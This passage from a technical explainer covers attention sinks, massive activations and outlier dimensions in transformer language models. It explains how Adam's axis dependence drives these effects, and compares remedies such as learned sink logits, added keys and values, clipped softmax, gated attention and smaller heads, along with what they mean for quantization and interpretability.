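Without weight decay, the largest activation more than triples, from 3,818 to 12,275, as expected when decay no longer counteracts the gradient updates, but fewer heads have a sink. The larger spike doesn't produce more sinks because RMSNorm gives the next block almost the same vector at either size. Training on twice as much text halves the spike but produces more sinks. The smaller spike fits the late decline McClendon and colleagues saw, although this is a single comparison.

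Sun, Canziani and colleagues interpret a higher sink ratio as a sign of healthy optimization. The run without learning rate decay is an exception, with more sinks but worse perplexity than the baseline. None of these settings removes massive activations or attention sinks.

### Why spikes line up with single dimensions

Rotating the residual stream leaves a transformer's predictions unchanged, so little in the architecture explains why large values concentrate in single dimensions instead of spreading over all of them. In 2023, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the cause. According to McClendon and colleagues, Elhage's team ruled out LayerNorm and limited numerical precision, and attributed this concentration to Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based.

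Adam divides each weight's gradient by that weight's own typical gradient size:

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η · mᵢ / (√vᵢ + ε)

Here mᵢ is a running average of the gradient for weight θᵢ, vᵢ is a running average of its square, and ε is a small constant. Suppose two weights have steady gradients of 1 and 0.01. Adam changes both by about η, which is a diagonal step. If the coordinates are rotated by 45 degrees, the gradients become about 0.70 and 0.71. Adam again moves equally along both axes, but in the original coordinates this step changes only the first weight. Ordinary gradient descent takes the same step in both coordinate systems. Because Adam's step depends on the choice of axes, Adam can favour some directions over others.

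He and colleagues tested both the normalization and the optimizer. They measured outliers by kurtosis. With sⱼ as the root-mean-square value of dimension j over all tokens,

kurtosis = mean of sⱼ⁴ / (mean of sⱼ²)²

Kurtosis equals 1 when all dimensions are equally large, and it equals the number of dimensions (768 in the smaller models) when one dimension is nonzero and all the others are zero. It became very large during training in every model with standard normalization. The models that used RMSNorm without gains had the highest kurtosis, so the gains can't be the cause.

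The researchers changed the axes using SOAP, an optimizer that rotates the weights into coordinates derived from their gradients, applies Adam there and rotates them back. The table shows the kurtosis of models with 125 million parameters, followed by their perplexity in brackets.

| Model | AdamW | SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.4 (15.40) | 5.1 (14.80) |
| Gated attention | 28.8 (14.99) | 16.7 (14.65) |
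| No standard normalization layers | 12.0 (14.96) | 1.2 (14.71) |

SOAP lowered the kurtosis and improved the perplexity in all three, and it reduced the standard model's 8-bit perplexity from 59.0 to 16.4. Elhage and colleagues had found a similar effect on outliers with random rotations. At a larger scale, McClendon and colleagues report that the usual outliers didn't appear when Park and colleagues trained a 1.4B model on a trillion tokens with an optimizer that avoids favoured axes.

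Kurtosis is limited as evidence here because it depends on the axes. If the first token's vector were very long but spread evenly over all dimensions, its kurtosis would be low, yet RMSNorm could still turn it into a constant key. SOAP may therefore remove massive activations, by their usual definition, without removing attention sinks. Measuring the vector's length, which doesn't depend on the axes, along with the sink ratio would show whether this happens.

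Adam also seems to help keep the spikes large. In Pythia-410m, McClendon and colleagues compared the gradient's push on the weights behind the large dimensions with the opposing effect of weight decay. The raw push was about 0.0001 per unit of weight, far below the decay of 0.01. After Adam's division it exceeded 0.01, because a small but steady gradient has a small vᵢ, so Adam amplifies it greatly. Raising ε weakens this amplification. In experiments by He and colleagues, raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ brought a 7B model's peak kurtosis below 10 but made training much slower.

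The model in the last row of the table replaces the usual normalization with two simpler measures:

h ← h + βF(h), with β less than 1

The factor β keeps the stream from growing too fast, and normalizing the queries and keys limits the attention scores. At 7 billion parameters, this model matched the loss of a standard one, and its peak kurtosis was below 10, compared with over 600 for the standard model. It trained on only 6 billion tokens, far fewer than a finished model would need, but the result is further evidence against the view that good models need outliers to rescale their other values.

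### Giving unused attention somewhere to go

If sinks absorb attention that a head can't use, a model with another way to discard that attention shouldn't need them. The table compares the main designs. The results come from different experiments, so they show what each change does but not which is best.

| Design | Tested in | Massive activations | Sinks at real tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
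| Learned key and value in each head | GPT-2 small | None | Most attention moves to the added key | None measured |
| 1 added to the softmax denominator | GPT-2 small | Remain | Removed in an earlier test | – |
| Learned sink logit in each head | GPT-OSS | None | None | No matched model |
| Gate for each output dimension | 7B | 3,818 → 202 | 46.0% → 4.5% of heads | Perplexity 10.1 → 10.0 |
| Gate for each head | 7B | 3,818 → 186 | 46.0% → 6.4% of heads | Perplexity unchanged |

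Sun, Chen and colleagues introduced the first design. Each head has a learned key k′ and value v′ that belong to no token, and its output for token t becomes

Σ aₜₛ vₛ + aₜ₀ v′, with aₜ₀ = exp(qₜ·k′ / √d) / Z

Here d is the length of the key, and Z is the sum of the exponentials for all earlier tokens, token t itself and the added key, so the shares still add up to one. The researchers compared the model with added keys and values to an ordinary GPT-2 and one with a learned token at the start of every text. All three models reached a validation score of 3.04. The paper calls this score perplexity, but it is almost certainly the loss, which would make the perplexity about 21. Only the model with the added keys and values had no massive activations.

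Another variant adds a learned vector v′ directly to the output of attention, without changing how much attention each token receives. Models with this variant still had massive activations, which suggests that they don't develop them just to add a constant. This agrees with the earlier finding that adding a value without a key hardly affects the sink.

Adding 1 to the denominator lets the shares sum to less than one:

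aₜₛ = exp(zₜₛ) / (1 + Σ exp(zₜᵣ))

where zₜₛ is the score between tokens t and s. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that massive activations survive this change too. The reason may be that the empty entry always has a score of zero. To give it half of the attention in competition with 4,095 tokens that score equally, a head must push all their scores down to −8.3. A large spike may still be an easier way to create that gap.

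A learned sink logit replaces the 1 with exp(b), where each head learns its own b:

aₜₛ = exp(zₜₛ) / (exp(b) + Σ exp(zₜᵣ))

With b at 8.3, the same head could leave half of its attention unused while the ordinary scores stayed at zero. Unlike qₜ·k′, b is the same for every query, so the unused share can vary between queries only through the ordinary scores. The closest controlled test is the earlier one, in which a learned key with its value fixed at zero replaced the first-token sink without raising the loss.

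Clipped softmax, which Bondarenko and colleagues proposed in 2023, stretches the shares slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and cuts off the excess:

clipped share = clip( (ζ − γ) · aₜₛ + γ, 0, 1 ), with ζ ≥ 1 and γ ≤ 0

If ζ is 1 and γ is −0.03, every attention share below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 4,096 tokens then adds nothing, without needing a sink. At the tenth token an even share is 0.1, which survives the clipping, so a head can't switch off this way near the start of a text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues didn't include clipping in their 7B experiments, and its effect at that size is unclear.

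### Gates

Bondarenko and colleagues also proposed a gate, and *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) developed the idea for larger models. The gate multiplies a head's output oₜ by factors between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token's vector xₜ:

oₜ′ = σ(W_g xₜ) ⊙ oₜ

Here σ is the sigmoid function. Dense and mixture-of-experts models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens had no attention sink when the gate was sparse, meaning that most of its factors were close to zero.

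Two more of the 7B models support the earlier conclusion that the gate has to depend on the text so far. A gate computed from the token's position left sinks in 41.1% of heads, and one computed from the token's original embedding, which represents the word but not its context, left them in 31.1%.

Gated models often reach a slightly lower loss, but this doesn't prove that sinks raise the loss of ordinary models. Without a gate, a head's value and output matrices combine into a single linear map. A gate between them makes the map nonlinear, and *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* identifies this as a separate reason for the improvement.

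Direct evidence that gates help quantization comes from a 125M model by He and colleagues, in which a gate reduced 8-bit perplexity from 63.4 to 16.2. However, the benefit depended on the training settings. Kurtosis rose from 4.5 to 28.8 when they removed dropout, which randomly disables parts of the model during training.

Outlier dimensions can persist in gated models. The second gate that Qiu and colleagues placed after each RMSNorm to reduce them has this form:

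y′ = σ(W₂ · SiLU(W₁ y)) ⊙ y

where y is the normalized vector and W₁ and W₂ are small matrices. In a 2B model this slowed computation by about 5%. In a 24.6B model with experts, it raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.8, and the model lost slightly less accuracy when quantized to 4 bits.

The second gate also made the choice of activation function in the feed-forward blocks less important. Replacing SiLU with a sigmoid limits how large the blocks' outputs can get. In a standard 2B model, this reduced the largest activation from 6,000 to 1,300 but raised the loss from 1.964 to 1.975. With both gates, the sigmoid version had a largest activation of 280 and a loss of 1.948, slightly better than the SiLU version's 1.951.

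### Smaller heads

Making the heads smaller also suppresses sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues kept 32 heads in each layer of a 7B model and varied the number of entries in each head's keys:

| Entries per head | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.1% | 291 | 11.3 |
| 16 | 9.8% | 315 | 10.8 |
| 32 | 27.9% | 829 | 10.5 |
| 64 | 37.7% | 2,112 | 10.3 |
| 128 | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |

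Part of the drop comes from attention having less total capacity. In the earlier comparison, where adding heads made up for their smaller size, the sink ratio with eight entries per head was 11.0% instead of 4.1%. But head size also matters when total capacity is the same. Eight heads of 128 entries have a sink more often than 32 heads of 32 entries, 37.1% compared with 27.9%.

Going from 128 entries to eight is a poor way to avoid sinks because it raises perplexity by about 12%. A gate suppresses sinks just as well with almost no drawback.

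### What released models do

Qiu and colleagues measured four large public models released between late 2024 and the end of 2025. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-A22B still have attention sinks, massive activations and outlier dimensions. Qwen3-Next, which uses gated attention, and GPT-OSS, which uses learned sinks, have some outlier dimensions but no massive activations.

In Qwen3-Next, the largest activation is only 38.5, and the sinks are weaker than in the other models that have them. The gate is probably not the only cause, because Qwen3-Next also uses linear attention in most layers. In a 2B experiment, switching entirely to linear attention reduced the largest activation from 6,000 to 510. Even both changes together may not be enough to prevent massive activations, since the researchers' own 24.6B model, which follows the design of Qwen3-Next and has the same kind of gate, reached 1,960.

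GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next show that designs without massive activations work at full scale. We can't tell from them what drawbacks the designs have, because nobody has released a version of either model that differs only in its attention.

### Has the constant only moved?

One objection to these designs is that they store the constant in a parameter instead of removing it. There is good evidence for this, because in the GPT-2 model with added keys and values, most of the attention goes to them, even in the first layer.

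Some vision transformers have extra learned tokens called registers, and the constant that massive activations supply can move to one of them. In the largest such model that Sun, Chen and colleagues examined, all massive activations occur in register 3. Accuracy stayed at 87.0% when the researchers replaced every register's vector in every layer with its average over 10,000 images.

Qiu and colleagues moved outlier dimensions into parameters on purpose. They multiplied the stream by a learned vector p before normalizing it:

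RMSNorm(p ⊙ x)

A large entry in p can replace a large entry in x. In one model, p reached 7.19 in dimension 1326, while the gain that follows shrank that dimension to 0.06 of its normalized size. In the 24.6B model, activations rose sharply during the first tenth of training and then fell quickly, perhaps because p had grown large enough to replace them. Adding p cut the largest activation from 1,960 to 988, but the model lost more accuracy at 4 bits than the one without p. The objection is therefore partly right for quantization, since moving an outlier can leave the rounding problem in place.

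Learned sinks may still help someone reading weights, because a parameter is easier to find than an activation. In Llama 2 7B, explaining a sink means following the first token through two attention blocks and two feed-forward blocks, then through RMSNorm and the key matrix. A learned sink logit is a single number per head, the score that another token must exceed to get more attention than the sink. With a learned key and value in GPT-2, the product W_Qᵀk′ gives the direction in the residual stream that sends attention to the added key, and W_O v′ gives the constant vector that the head then adds.

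Removing the spikes should also make connection weights easier to compare, because RMSNorm would no longer weaken a connection far more at a spike token than at other tokens.

The designs are not equally good for this purpose. A sink logit leaves the product W_O W_V unchanged, so researchers can still use it to see what a head copies. A gate for each output dimension turns it into

W_O · diag(gₜ) · W_V

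where gₜ holds the gate's factors for token t. The map now depends on the text, and composition scores based on W_O W_V no longer describe what the head does at any particular token. A gate with one factor per head avoids most of this problem, because it changes the strength of the map but not its direction. It suppresses sinks and spikes almost as well, so it may be the better choice for a gated model that people intend to study.

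Sun, Chen and colleagues suggested that their added keys and values could make attention easier to interpret, but they didn't test this. One could train two GPT-2 models that are identical except that one has a sink logit, compute composition scores for both, and remove the highest-scoring connections to see how often each model's behaviour changes. If the scores predicted the effects of removal better in the model with the sink logit, moving the constant into a parameter would have made the weights more readable.
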